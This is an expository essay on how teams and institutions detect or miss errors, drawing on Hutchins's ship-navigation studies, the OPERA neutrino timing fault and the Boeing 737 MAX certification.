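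One of their examples shows the value of this experience. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbour entrance, someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by 16:00. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in four hours and marked that distance from the harbour. If the ship was 10 miles out and making 10 knots, the mark would be 40 miles out, and the ship would need three hours to reach it and four more to return. The correct method is to set aside the hour needed to get home from the present position and divide the other three equally between going out and coming back, which allows the ship to go 15 miles farther west. A more experienced sailor who was watching objected that the ship couldn't reach the novice's mark and be back in time. Seifert and Hutchins suggest that the novice had started from a more familiar problem, finding the distance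 to a known place. An expert who recognises this can explain the mistake as well as correct the answer.

The experienced sailor could step in because the novice was working in plain view. Hutchins uses the term "horizon of observation" for the part of the team's work that a member can see or hear. The intercom and the recorder's habit of repeating bearings aloud widen this horizon, since several people hear each number. The technician who had never been on deck for an arrival had a much narrower horizon.

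A wider horizon has drawbacks. Sailors who can hear everything are more easily distracted, and a computer simulation in Hutchins's book suggests that more communication doesn't always help a group. When work is heavy, people make more mistakes because of stress and have less time to notice anyone else's.

Some ships appointed an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watched the team and judged its results without doing any of the calculations. This person could ask whether the plotted position made sense given what was visible outside. But the team loses a skilled worker, and the evaluator may notice an error later than someone taking part in the calculation would.

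Seifert and Hutchins also consider making the bearing takers less narrow. The gyrocompass display showed only part of the scale at a time. Showing the full circle of directions would remind the bearing takers what the numbers meant, and they might then notice implausible readings themselves. But a sailor who expects a certain bearing may be more inclined to see it, which would make the readings a weaker check on what the team already believes.

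The study supports these explanations but can't measure how much each feature contributes. Seifert and Hutchins say they know of no way to quantify the trade-offs. All the teams they watched did their job satisfactorily, so there was no failing team to compare them with.

### Losing the gyrocompass

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a ship's navigation team that could no longer follow its usual procedure. An engineering breakdown cut the ship's propulsion and disabled its gyrocompass as it was entering harbour. A large ship takes a long time to stop without its engines, so the team still needed to know where the ship was.

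Without the gyrocompass, a bearing taker can measure only the relative bearing, the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark. To draw a line on the chart, someone must convert this to a direction from true north:

true bearing = relative bearing + magnetic compass heading + deviation + variation

Deviation corrects for the effect of the ship's own metal on the compass, and changes with the ship's heading. Variation is the local difference between magnetic north and true north. Easterly corrections are positive and westerly ones are negative. Suppose a landmark is 30° to the right of the bow, the compass shows a heading of 320°, and the corrections are 2° and 14° east. The sum is 366°, and subtracting 360° gives a true bearing of 006°.

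Each bearing needs three additions, so a fix from three bearings needs nine, on top of the team's usual work. If the sailors take all three bearings at the same moment, the heading and the two corrections are the same for each. The team can then add those terms once, with two additions, and add the result to each relative bearing, for a total of five additions. This also makes the work easier to divide, because the person who works out the ship's true heading doesn't need to know anything about the landmarks.

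According to Hutchins, the team searched rather chaotically, trying different ways to do the calculation and to share it, before it settled into a stable arrangement. In hindsight, the result looked like something a good designer might have produced. Some of it came from deliberate thought, but the division of labour arose mostly without reflection, as each person adapted to what seemed to be needed at that moment. For example, if a colleague keeps asking a sailor for the same sum, the sailor may start to have it ready. If the colleague then stops working it out, the two have divided the task without either proposing it.

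Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did. The members may have understood the arrangement only once they were using it. This is encouraging for teams that face a problem no one has planned for, but one recovery can't show how often such a search succeeds.

The search is also dangerous. If the team forgets the deviation, all three bearings shift by the same angle, and with landmarks placed as in the square, the lines will still meet neatly. Colleagues are also less likely to catch the mistake because everyone is busy with unfamiliar arithmetic.

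### Did the team understand more than its members?

Hutchins's critics mostly admire his observations but dispute his interpretation of them. In *Naval Collective Intelligence*, Shalizi objects to the idea that the ship itself has representations. He sees the chart as an external aid like any other, which the sailor in charge of the plot looks at. Nothing the book describes seems to require a thought that one person couldn't have. One person could do the whole calculation given enough time, and the Navy divides it because fixes near shore come in such quick succession. Shalizi adds that Hutchins has no real theory of how people think together, but grants that nobody else does either.

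His first objection limits what the case can show about divided teams. The *Palau*'s bearing takers could be narrow because more senior people understood the entire method. According to Keller and Bazerman's symposium, no one was aware of everything at any moment, but senior members might know everyone's work. The case is good evidence that a team can divide up observation while a few members understand the whole, but much weaker evidence that a team could recognise a failure that none of its members would understand.

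The recovery from the breakdown isn't necessarily stronger evidence, even though the team used a solution before anyone had grasped it. Using a procedure successfully doesn't show that anyone knows why it works or when it will stop working. If the ship turns, for example, the deviation changes, and a team that keeps using the old figure will get wrong bearings. Someone has to know this, or at least follow a rule written by someone who did.

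Button (1997), in *Book Review*, argues that a reader could remove all the language of cognition and computation from Hutchins's account without weakening its description of the work. If so, "distributed cognition" describes the team rather than explaining its success. Either way, the third line exposes a bad bearing, and experienced sailors recognise mistakes in jobs they used to do.

### What made the problem manageable

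The navigators knew they needed two numbers to give the ship's position on a chart, and they knew how each bearing limited the possible answers. A group judging whether a complicated machine is safe may not agree on what to measure or how to fit its members' findings together. Without that agreement, it has no equivalent of the large triangle to signal an error.

Generations of navigators and engineers had also prepared the harbour for this task, so much of the work of making the observations fit together was done long before the ship arrived. Latour criticises Hutchins for writing as if sailors directly compared the chart with the world. He points out that some of the landmarks stood where they did because of the chart, and that the same body of engineers and cartographers was responsible for both.

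The team also got a new set of bearings every few minutes, so it could correct most errors before they did harm. Automation can take this advantage away. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket after its GPS receiver lost the satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing. *On Your Watch Automation on the Bridge* uses the accident to argue that automation creates new ways to go wrong and delays both the consequences of an error and the chance to detect it.

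Finally, nobody on the *Palau* was trying to deceive the plotter. A careless mistake in one bearing usually keeps the three lines from meeting closely, because the other two bearings are independent of it. Someone who controlled all three could choose a false position and send the bearings a ship there would report, and the lines would meet exactly at that position.

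## A physics collaboration in which no author can check the whole result

The *Palau*'s senior sailors had done most of the jobs below them, so a few people on the bridge could follow the whole calculation. In many large physics experiments, nobody can follow all the work. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes one such case, a 1983 paper with 99 authors that measured how often high-energy light produces short-lived "charmed" particles. William Bugg, a physicist who took part, told Hardwig that making the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then examined more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that involved charm.

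Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimenters, so none could have made the changes to theory the result might require. They also depended on other people to design and maintain the equipment.

### Knowing something on trust

Suppose A has evidence for a claim, and B has none but has good reason to think that A has done the necessary research. Hardwig argues that B then has a good reason to believe the claim, but still no evidence for it, because the case for the claim is no stronger once B has heard about A's work. By the same reasoning, a paper signed by 99 people has not been confirmed 99 times. B could investigate A's competence, but would have to ask other experts and so rely on them too. People who insisted on checking everything themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

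Hardwig then extends the chain to five people. A knows m, and B knows n. C accepts m from A and knows that m implies o. D accepts n from B and o from C, and knows that n and o together imply p. E hears p from D. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence for p, so does anybody know it?

Hardwig offers two answers. One is that D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that only the community of five knows p, so its members can say "we know" but not "I know". Dewitt, in *Group agency and epistemic dependency*, replies that a group can hold a belief and an individual can rely on the group as on any other expert, so we don't have to choose between the two answers. Shevchenko (2024), in *On epistemic dependence*, warns that accepting such dependence uncritically can separate knowledge from understanding.

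For finding errors, that separation matters more than who can be said to "know". If A is wrong about m, then C and D can reason perfectly and still reach a false conclusion, and nothing in their own work will show it. Hardwig notes that scientists repeat one another's experiments only when the experiment is important and "something seems fishy about it". In 2011 a collaboration in Italy obtained a result that met both conditions.

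### Sixty nanoseconds early

OPERA was a 1,300-tonne detector under the Gran Sasso massif. Physicists built it to study how neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost undisturbed, change from one type to another. The neutrinos came from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. Light would cover that distance in about 2.44 milliseconds. According to CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011), the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 ns and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 ns. They seemed to travel faster than light by about 25 parts in a million, which Einstein's theory of relativity rules out.

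Measuring the neutrinos' velocity required a precise distance and precise times at both ends. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) describe how different specialists calibrated each part in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*.

| Part of the measurement | Calibration | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | GPS survey, extended underground through a road tunnel | 20 cm (0.7 ns) |
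| Departure from CERN | Beam monitor compared with two faster sensors | 5 ns |
| Link between the clocks at each end | Swiss metrology institute in 2008, German institute in 2011 | 1.7 ns |
| Fibre from the surface to OPERA's master clock | Two methods, in 2006 and 2007 | 1 ns |
| Detector response | Laser pulses and simulation | 2.3 ns and 3 ns |

A small survey error could not explain the result, since light travels 18 metres in 60 ns. Engineers also calibrated the fibre carefully. They sent a signal down the working fibre and a spare one, and recorded the difference between the two delays. They then sent a signal down the working fibre and back up the spare, which gave the sum of the delays. Adding the two figures and halving the total gave a delay of 40,996 ns in the working fibre. A portable atomic clock gave the same answer a year later. The calibration was correct when the engineers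 made it, but Adam and colleagues report no further measurement until December 2011.

Analysts also looked for errors in the neutrino data by comparing day with night, summer with spring and autumn, and strong beams with weak ones. They found no significant differences. But these comparisons couldn't reveal an error that affected every group equally, and all 15,000 or so neutrino times depended on the same equipment.

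Some members wanted more checks before the collaboration announced anything. Physics World's *'Tension' emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) reports that a majority voted to release the paper and about ten senior members declined to sign it. One of them, Caren Hagner, said, "There are so many things that people outside can't check." The dissenters wanted an independent statistical analysis and a second set of arrival times, based on electric charge instead of light. The charge signals were also timed by the master clock, so they would have had the same timing errors unless someone had also remeasured the fibre.

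CERN helped to test the statistical method. Its usual beam pulses lasted 10.5 microseconds, and nobody could tell when within a pulse a particular neutrino had started out, so analysts had to compare the shape of the departing pulses with the spread of arrival times. In October and November 2011, CERN sent pulses only three nanoseconds long, which let OPERA time 20 neutrinos individually. They still seemed to arrive early. This test confirmed only the statistical method, because it used the same fibre and master clock as before, but CERN wrote in an update to its *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* that the test "confirms the accuracy of OPERA's timing measurement".

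### A loose connection and a fast clock

In December 2011 the team measured the fibre delay again and found it was 73.2 ns longer than in 2006 and 2007. By mid-February they had traced the difference to a badly connected optical cable. It let through less light, so the electrical signal in the receiving circuit rose more slowly and took longer to trigger the clock. The clock was therefore behind and recorded too early a time for each neutrino. Once the team restored the connection, the delay returned to within 2 ns of its original value.

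Separately, the master clock ran fast, gaining 124 ns per second. When engineers fed in test signals one millisecond apart, the detector recorded each gap as 0.124 ns too long. The clock reset every 0.6 seconds, so the error grew from zero to about 74 ns in each cycle. This made neutrinos seem late and offset part of the error caused by the cable.

Reich (2012), in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*, puts the combined effect of the two faults at around 60 ns. After correcting both, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 ns early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 ns and a systematic uncertainty of about 8 ns, which is consistent with the speed of light.

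OPERA's spokesman and its physics coordinator resigned in March 2012 after a majority voted no confidence in them, short of the two-thirds needed to remove them. The spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, defended releasing an "uncomfortable" result and then looking for its cause. Publication brought useful suggestions and rival measurements, but Hagner was right that outsiders could not do everything, since only people with access to the timing system could find the loose connection.

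### What the neighbouring detectors added

Another detector, LVD, stood about 160 metres from OPERA in the same underground laboratory. Muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, sometimes travelled almost horizontally through a thin part of the mountain and crossed OPERA and then LVD. If both detectors' clocks were stable, the average difference between their recorded times should have stayed the same from year to year.

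In *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) compared 306 of these muons, recorded between 2007 and 2012. The average time difference was 668 ns from August 2008 to December 2011, and 595 ns before and after. The shift of 73 ± 9 ns matches the delay from the bad connection. LVD's timing had been stable, so the fault was in OPERA. The comparison didn't depend on CERN's clocks or the distance to Geneva, and it showed that the fault had been present throughout the neutrino measurements of 2009 to 2011.

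The two teams thus had distributed knowledge of the shift for years, though neither could see it in its own records. They had begun comparing muons for a different reason, to study large cosmic-ray showers.

A third detector, ICARUS, timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses of late 2011. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reported that they arrived 0.3 ns early, with uncertainties of 4.9 ns and 9.0 ns, which was compatible with the speed of light and not with OPERA's announcement. CERN described the timing as independent of OPERA's, but only part of it was. ICARUS had its own fibre connection, which its team calibrated in December 2011, but it used the same GPS link and the same timing equipment at CERN. An error in those shared parts could have misled both experiments, so their disagreement pointed to the parts they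 did not share.

ICARUS also tested OPERA's claim without timing the neutrinos. Theorists had calculated that neutrinos moving faster than light should lose energy by producing electron-positron pairs. The ICARUS team looked for these pairs in the same beam, found none, and inferred that any excess over the speed of light was at least a thousand times smaller than OPERA had reported.

In May 2012, ICARUS timed 25 more neutrinos with better equipment. *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) gives a 0.10 ns difference between their travel time and light's, with uncertainties of 0.67 ns and 2.39 ns. That June, CERN announced that measurements by ICARUS, LVD, OPERA and Borexino were all consistent with neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

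### If the result had looked normal

Physicists had reason to distrust OPERA's overall result because it violated the speed-of-light limit, even though each part had passed its check. Without that limit, they might never have found the faults. One fault, a bad connection, had been there for three years when OPERA announced its result. The ordinary GPS timing at the two sites was accurate only to about 100 ns, which was enough for the experiment's main work.

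A less surprising error could easily have gone undetected. OPERA's last uncorrected result had the neutrinos arriving 57.8 ns early, about 51 ns more than the corrected result. This suggests that the fast clock offset roughly 20 of the 73 ns that the connection added. If the clock had been the only fault, the neutrinos would have seemed to arrive about 15 ns late. That is less than one and a half times the combined uncertainty, and slightly late neutrinos don't contradict relativity. If the connection had added only 20 ns, the two faults would have cancelled out, and OPERA would have published the right speed despite a faulty timing system.

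Collaborations can look for faults without waiting for a strange result. OPERA could have remeasured its fibre every year and compared its muons with LVD's as they came in. Allowing for the clock's drift, the average time difference between the two detectors for the last four months of 2008 was already about 90 ns greater than in 2007, about six times the uncertainty. Someone looking for a shift might have noticed it before OPERA recorded any of the neutrinos used in its speed measurement.

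### Spreading people over rival methods

OPERA's specialists worked on links in a single chain, where one bad link could spoil the result. Researchers can also divide their work by pursuing rival approaches to the same question, so that one can succeed where another fails. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that a scientific community should often do this even when everyone agrees which approach is better. For example, continental drift seemed to face overwhelming objections in the 1920s and 1930s, but Kitcher thinks it was useful that a few geologists kept working on it.

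Kitcher's main example is a molecule whose structure chemists could find either from X-ray photographs or by building models. Each method's chance of success rises with the number of people using it, but each extra person adds less than the one before. If n people use a method, Kitcher supposes, its chance of success is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance it would have with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method will work, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two. With N people in all, the best number to assign to method 1 is

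n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, with p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.2. The formula gives 11.3, and the best whole number is 11.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the better method | 20 | 0 | 49% |
| Best division | 11 | 9 | 70% |
| Division among prize-seekers | 14 | 6 | 68% |

The last row shows what happens if each chemist only wants to win a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A method then becomes less attractive as more chemists use it. With these numbers, chemists switch until 14 use method 1 and 6 use method 2, after which nobody gains by switching. Kitcher concludes that ambition can sometimes serve a community better than a pure desire to follow the best method.

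The mechanism can fail when a method needs several people before it makes any progress, because nobody will want to be the first to try it. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole team might solve this. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that a good distribution of effort depends on institutions as well as individual incentives.

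Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer once a method produces it. OPERA's specialists could not tell whether their total was correct by looking at it. Rival approaches helped them because ICARUS and LVD could show when an answer was wrong.

### How much researchers should tell one another

Researchers working on rival approaches can still agree too soon if they follow one another's results closely. Zollman (2007) showed in computer simulations that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about their colleagues' results, though it takes longer to reach the right answer.

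*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with doctors who must choose between an old drug and a new one. The old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors think it might be 49.9%. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, sees how a batch of patients responds, and updates their belief using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.

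Suppose a doctor is 55% confident that the new drug is better. A colleague then reports that it worked for only 470 of 1,000 patients, a run of bad luck that would happen about once in forty batches. By Bayes's rule, the doctor's confidence falls to 49%, so the doctor goes back to the old drug. If every doctor sees the same report, they may all switch back. Nobody then collects more data on the new drug, so they never discover the mistake. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, some will probably keep using the new drug, and their results can later persuade the others.

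Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) tested whether this finding depended on the numbers Zollman had chosen. They varied the new drug's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the batch size from 1 to 6,000 and the community from 4 to 100 people, with at least 10,000 runs for each combination. Less contact made the community noticeably more reliable only when the problem was hard, with few researchers, small batches and a tiny difference between the options. Otherwise it only slowed learning, and in the preprint they called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation".

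The mechanism Zollman identified still matters for hard problems. A community can abandon a good option after early bad luck and then stop collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. It could prevent this by gathering larger batches of evidence before drawing conclusions, or by asking some members to keep testing the option that seems worse, without restricting communication.

The simulation in Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* concerns interpretations rather than test results. Each simulated person has a set of linked ideas, some supporting and some conflicting with one another, and settles on an interpretation that makes them fit together. If the people influence one another strongly from the start, they tend to settle on the same interpretation, even if it fits the evidence badly. If they first think separately, they reach a wider range of interpretations but may then find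 it hard to agree. The simulation shows how a group can get stuck on an interpretation that fits the evidence badly, but not how often real groups do.

These models seem to conflict with the hidden-profile experiments, in which people formed opinions before sharing their facts and then chose badly, but the two differ in who can get the evidence. Every doctor in Zollman's model can test both drugs, so a doctor who hears less from colleagues can still gather the same kind of evidence. Members of a hidden-profile group can learn some facts only from a colleague. Specialists who each hold different evidence should therefore share their observations early, even if they wait to share their interpretations. OPERA and LVD shared only the time of each muon, which was enough to reveal the shift.

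## The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The people who certified the Boeing 737 MAX had no warning as clear as the faster-than-light neutrinos that made OPERA's physicists suspect their result. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), approved the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. In both cases, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. Most pilots did not learn that this software existed until after the first crash.

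Two investigations reconstructed how this software passed certification. The FAA commissioned *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after receiving about 600,000 pages of records.

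### What the software did

In 2011 Boeing needed a rival to Airbus's new fuel-efficient A320neo and chose to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers mounted the engines farther forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In a tight, fast turn during testing, pilots felt the control column's resistance slacken as they pulled back, which FAA rules don't allow.

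Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but chose software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack became too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

In the original design, MCAS could tilt the stabiliser by up to 0.6°. It acted only at high speed and when both the angle of attack and the g-force of the turn were above set levels. Test pilots later found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing therefore extended MCAS to low speeds and ordinary g-forces, and raised its limit to 2.5°. After this change, a false angle reading could trigger MCAS in gentle flight, where the g-force would previously have been too low to activate it.

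MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27° per second. The new limit increased the maximum duration of a single command from about two seconds to nine, after which MCAS could act again.

Boeing had already used a system called MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46. That version took readings from at least two sensors, had limited power over the tail and moved it only once per activation. Pilots could override the system by pulling back on the column. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as new, partly because the tanker already had it.

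### Who assessed what

At Boeing, the team that designed each system also assessed its safety. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, nobody assessed MCAS as a complete function. The analyses were spread over several documents, some of which reused work from the previous 737. Boeing analysed the effects of failures using a version of the software requirements that contained only high-speed values. It added the low-speed values in the next revision and certified the revision after that. It never updated the safety assessment, because it considered high-speed flight the critical case.

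Boeing's analysis of sensor failures covered only one combination, in which one angle sensor stopped working while the other gave false readings. Boeing had already classed this combination as catastrophic, so it didn't revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But the analysis didn't assess the danger of a single false reading, which is more likely than the two failures together and which MCAS made far more dangerous.

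The team also questioned one of Boeing's probability calculations. Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as "hazardous", which meant its probability could be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the malfunction by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance of the aircraft being in a certain part of its operating range. The malfunction itself could then have a probability as high as 1 in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The team thought the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

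The FAA was formally responsible for checking these analyses, but US law lets the agency delegate such work to a manufacturer's employees, as most countries' regulators do. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45 people, including 24 engineers, for all of Boeing's airliners. The House committee reports that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans.

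The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the two main safety documents that covered MCAS. It delegated approval of one, the stabiliser analysis, in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other, the flight-computer analysis, because some information needed correcting, but it left Boeing to approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

FAA engineers knew that MCAS existed, but the documents they received did not explain its sensor inputs or the limits of its power, and Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe its use at low speed. Officials and Boeing wrote 88 "issue papers", which set out questions for them to resolve, but none was specifically about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that fully informed FAA engineers would probably have required one. That paper would probably have shown that the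 stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots move with the control column.

A separate FAA group decided how much training pilots needed. On 30 March 2016, the day Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked this group for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official who approved the request did not know about the redesign.

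Human-factors specialists, who study how people use machines, might have asked how a crew would cope with MCAS. But Boeing hadn't identified MCAS as something these specialists needed to examine, so nobody designed tests for it. The FAA also had very few human-factors specialists.

In a paper on training, the FAA raised the concern that many small differences from the previous 737 might together require more training than planned. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering the differences together and that FAA guidance didn't require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

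### The facts that needed combining

| Who | What they knew |
|---|---|
| Boeing engineers and test pilots, 2012 | In a simulator, one pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" |
| Boeing's sensor-failure analysts | How a false angle reading would affect an aircraft without MCAS |
| A Boeing employee with delegated FAA authority, December 2015 | MCAS might be vulnerable to the failure of one sensor |
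| Boeing's 737 MAX leaders, March 2016 | MCAS would act at low speed and move the tail up to 2.5° |
| Boeing engineers, June 2016 | Repeated activations could leave the aircraft badly out of trim |
| FAA training official, March 2016 | The crew's manual would not mention MCAS |

The danger comes from these facts in combination. One faulty sensor can set off MCAS soon after take-off, when the aircraft is still near the ground. MCAS pushes the nose down, and does so again after the pilots correct it. The false reading also sets off other alarms, so the crew may be slow to notice that the stabilizer on the tail is moving, and their manual doesn't mention MCAS.

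The FAA's rules for updated aircraft made the link between the angle-of-attack sensors and MCAS easy to miss. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must reassess what it has changed and the areas affected by the change. This covered MCAS but not the sensors, which were the same as on the previous 737 and were not affected by MCAS, even though MCAS relied on their readings. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the rule. It concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing process, although it doubted whether the aircraft met some individual requirements.

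People at Boeing came close to making the connection. In December 2015 an employee with delegated authority asked by email whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS. In June 2016, after a flight test in which MCAS had worked against a pilot's attempts to trim the aircraft, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up in a "large mistrim". That month an adviser also asked what a faulty angle reading would do, and a colleague answered, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. A team can see part of a danger in testing, ask the right questions, and still fail if it accepts a wrong answer without checking it.

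Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign and was the obvious person to combine the facts. He told the House committee that when he approved it, he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He had relied on the advice of engineers, none of whom he directly supervised. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish whether Boeing had an independent safety group to coordinate the analyses. It found that Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot or test pilots to judge how systems worked together, although the descriptions they needed were scattered.

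Information also failed to pass between airline crews. The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated on the same aircraft because of the same sensor. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not the movement of the stabiliser or the use of the cutout switches. The next crew had to work out the problem themselves, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed.

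### Why nobody stopped it

Fragmented information clearly contributed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that details of MCAS reached "disconnected groups" within the FAA, and that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That is a judgement about what would have happened, but the documents support it. For example, the people who approved the change to the manual did not know what the engineers had just changed.

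Someone who combined all the facts about the sensor and the tail might still have approved the design, because Boeing and the FAA shared a mistaken assumption about pilots. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. Boeing applied the same four seconds to airline pilots. In that time MCAS would move the stabiliser by a little over 1°, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. Boeing also assumed that the crew would restore the trim after each activation, so that several activations would be no worse than one.

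The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure. It cites a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. Unlike an airline crew on an ordinary flight, a test pilot knows which fault is coming and how to respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examines this difference. Aerospace America reports that the agency found that the combination of alerts, including a violent shaking of the control column that warns of a stall, did not prompt the accident crews to perform the correct procedure immediately.

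Simulator sessions could also make recovery seem too easy. Pilots who cut power to the stabiliser have to move it by turning a wheel by hand, which gets harder the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim. The wheel in Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce that resistance.

Boeing had evidence against the four-second assumption from the 2012 simulator test. It recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. One of them gives about four seconds as the typical reaction time, which may have made the slow pilot look like an exception. But airlines employ thousands of pilots, so if a design is safe only with a typical reaction time, some pilot will eventually react too slowly.

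Commercial pressure helps explain how Boeing employees described MCAS. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The employees agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. A Boeing employee with authority delegated by the FAA approved the plan.

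These minutes are direct evidence that cost influenced how Boeing described MCAS, but they don't show why MCAS used one sensor. The engineers may simply have followed the design of Speed Trim, which had a single channel and didn't compare sensors. The House committee found that managers rejected at least one other safety feature, a computed airspeed that pilots could compare with the measured one, because of its cost and the risk that it would require simulator training.

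Pressure could also discourage the people the FAA relied on from reporting problems. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees with delegated authority, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Under Boeing's procedures, they were to try to resolve difficulties internally before consulting FAA engineers, and to submit a summary of any conversation with the agency.

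The clearest evidence that Boeing withheld information concerns a different part of the aircraft, an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing complained to a supplier that the alert did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. It planned to fix the software in 2020, and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. FAA safety regulations did not require the alert, but Boeing had to deliver it in working order once it was part of the approved design.

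The record of what Boeing disclosed about MCAS itself is more mixed. Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and as a new system. The committee accepts that Boeing provided information, some of which described MCAS as new. It found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the slow reaction in the simulator, which at least four employees with delegated authority knew about. No rule required Boeing to report the reaction. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew of the redesign when asking to remove MCAS from the manual. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

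An integrator at the FAA could not have combined facts that Boeing withheld, however well the agency's own offices communicated. But the withholding doesn't explain why Boeing itself failed to combine them. Each fact in the table was known to someone at Boeing, and together the facts implied the danger. Better integration inside Boeing could have revealed it, provided someone also questioned the four-second assumption and had the authority to delay the programme.

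### What changed afterwards

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The FAA's review of the redesign (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too high. A separate board of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing evaluated the work (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

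These repairs dealt with one aircraft, but investigators also wanted to change how the FAA assesses others. The NTSB made seven recommendations, which according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) included better methods for validating assumptions about pilots and similar reassessments of most other passenger aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed making reviews of the whole aircraft, including its crew, mandatory and having safety analysts who are independent of the designers. It also wanted manufacturers to assume that a change affects the entire aircraft until they show otherwise, which is close to hazard analysis that starts from the whole system.

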